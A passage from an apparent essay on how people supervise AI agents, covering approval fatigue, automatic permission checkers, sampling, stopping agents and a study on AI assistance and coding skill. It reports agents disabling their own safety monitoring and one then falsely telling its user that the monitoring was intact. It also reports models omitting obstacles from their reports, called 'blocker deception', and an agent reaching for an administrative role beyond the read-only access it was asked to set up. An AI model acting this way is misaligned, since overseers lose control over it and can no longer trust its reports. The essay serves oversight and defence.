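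The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic checker. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approving becoming a habit. Anthropic reported in another study that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which gives them plenty of time to form one. Many users also avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

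Users pay more attention to some decisions than others. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting. Some of those rejections may only reflect taste, but a person can judge a plan because it describes the whole task and the user sees it before spending an hour clicking "yes". The caseworker would probably have noticed "close claims with no reply by 4 p.m." in an eight-line plan.

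### Skill, complacency or a better agent

An operator may approve fewer individual steps because they have learned which ones are safe, because they have stopped checking, or because the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less is appropriate when the work needs it less.

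Logs of approvals can't separate these explanations. An employer would need to combine them with information about what went wrong.

| What to look at | If the operator is skilled | If the operator is complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | She catches most of them, even late in the day | She misses more as the session goes on |
| Timing of interruptions | They come soon after the agent goes wrong | They come when the agent is slow |
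| Work she lets run unchecked | Mostly work she can undo | Everything, including live records |
| Mistakes found later | Few were visible while she was supervising | Many were visible to anyone who looked |

To find out whether the agent has improved, the employer could give the old and new versions the same tasks with nobody supervising. If the new version makes half as many mistakes, an operator who intervenes half as often may be just as careful as before.

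Comparing new users with experienced ones can also mislead, because people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusts it more. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change.

Anthropic's one comparison that includes actual harm covers sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the figures don't establish that manual approval caused the harm. But they are evidence against the idea that it reliably prevents harm.

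### Two disclosures from OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine technical work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place.

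Knowledge of mechanism wouldn't have helped the operators much, because OpenAI itself had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. Procedural knowledge would have helped most. An operator who knows how to restrict an agent's access can block it from the monitoring, and one who knows where to find the record of changes doesn't need to ask the agent what it did. Institutional knowledge matters earlier, because someone has to know which team depends on the alerts before deciding that the agent mustn't touch them.

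The second disclosure came in November, with two new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions than an earlier model in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in the company's programming agent greatly reduced the omissions.

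A person supervising AI agents most needs to know how the agents behave. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to compare the rents on 400 claims with a housing register, and the register for one district, with 60 of the claims, won't open. The agent reports 12 discrepancies and doesn't mention the district, so nothing in the report looks wrong. If she knows that agents sometimes don't report problems they ran into, she will ask how many claims it compared and check the answer against the output file, which has 340 rows instead of 400.

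Most caseworkers wouldn't look for this in a company's announcement of a new model, so someone in their office has to read these announcements and pass on the parts that affect their work.

### Reviewing code that somebody else wrote

A programmer who supervises an agent often has to approve code she didn't write. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance affects how well people understand the code they have just produced. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

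Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and this practice may explain their higher scores.

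How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left the coding or debugging to it typically averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain its code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had only two to seven members each. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to start with.

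The experiment studied learning something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which Bainbridge's argument would predict. The participants also didn't review an agent's work, and their quiz scores are only indirect evidence of how well they would do it. In the simulated factory described earlier, people who did better on a written test didn't run the process any better. An agent does more of the work than the assistant in this study, so its effect on learning could be larger, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

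Even so, the result is awkward for an employer who expects junior staff to learn by delegating to an agent and then to catch its mistakes. A software team could reserve some tasks for unaided work, and ask reviewers to explain what a change does or predict how it will handle an unusual input before they approve it. The result supports part of the technical view, although the knowledge that matters here is of programming rather than of how AI works. The radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions had a similar advantage in their knowledge of scans.

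### When nobody can watch every step

If one person supervises ten agents and each acts every ten seconds, she has one second to review each action. No course will make that enough time, and someone could reasonably object that operator literacy is pointless here because real-time supervision is impossible.

Software can do part of the supervision. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. On a different set of commands, designed to get past the checker, it still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

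The objection is right about watching every step, but the operator still has to set limits, sample the work and stop the system, and these jobs also require knowledge.

The most reliable limits don't depend on how an agent interprets an instruction. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The checker blocked it. If the agent's account had lacked permission to assign that role, the attempt would have failed even if nobody had noticed it. The caseworker's office could let the agent write to claimants and update addresses but give it no way to close a claim.

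Limits can also reserve a person's attention for the actions that matter. Claude classified only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's February sample as irreversible. An operator whose approval was needed only for those actions would see about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough to read properly. Deciding what counts as irreversible takes institutional knowledge. A programmer may think a closed claim is easy to reopen, while the caseworker knows that the claimant could lose a month's rent in the meantime.

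Sampling works well for finding common mistakes. If the agent wrongly closed 140 of the 540 claims it reported as resolved, and the caseworker opens ten of the 540 at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if it made a single disastrous mistake, such as sending one person's medical records to another claimant, her chance of finding it is about 2%. She needs a limit on what the agent can do to prevent that kind of error, because she can't count on a sample to reveal it. She also has to choose the ten files herself, since an agent asked for examples of its work might pick unrepresentative ones.

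Even stopping an agent requires a person to know what is going on. Gaube and colleagues describe taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but someone who has seen only a progress bar for six hours doesn't know enough to do it. If the caseworker stops the agent after it has written to 300 people, she needs a list of who has received a letter and what it asked for, and she needs to know whether any other agents it started are still running. An office can rehearse stopping the agent with fictional claims to find out whether she can get this information.

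She can also decide in advance when the agent should stop. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The benefits office could have its agent pause if more than 5% of claimants complain, or if it reaches a type of case that wasn't in the trial. With a rule like this, nobody has to be watching at the right moment, but somebody must be available when the agent pauses and have time to investigate why.

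Some tasks may be impossible to supervise in these ways. Gaube and colleagues list as an open question what to do when effective human oversight is impossible. One option is to keep agents off the task, and the caseworker may be the first to see that this is necessary. Her manager may still prefer a report of 540 resolved claims, particularly if the office has a target for them, so she needs to know who else can withdraw the agent's access.
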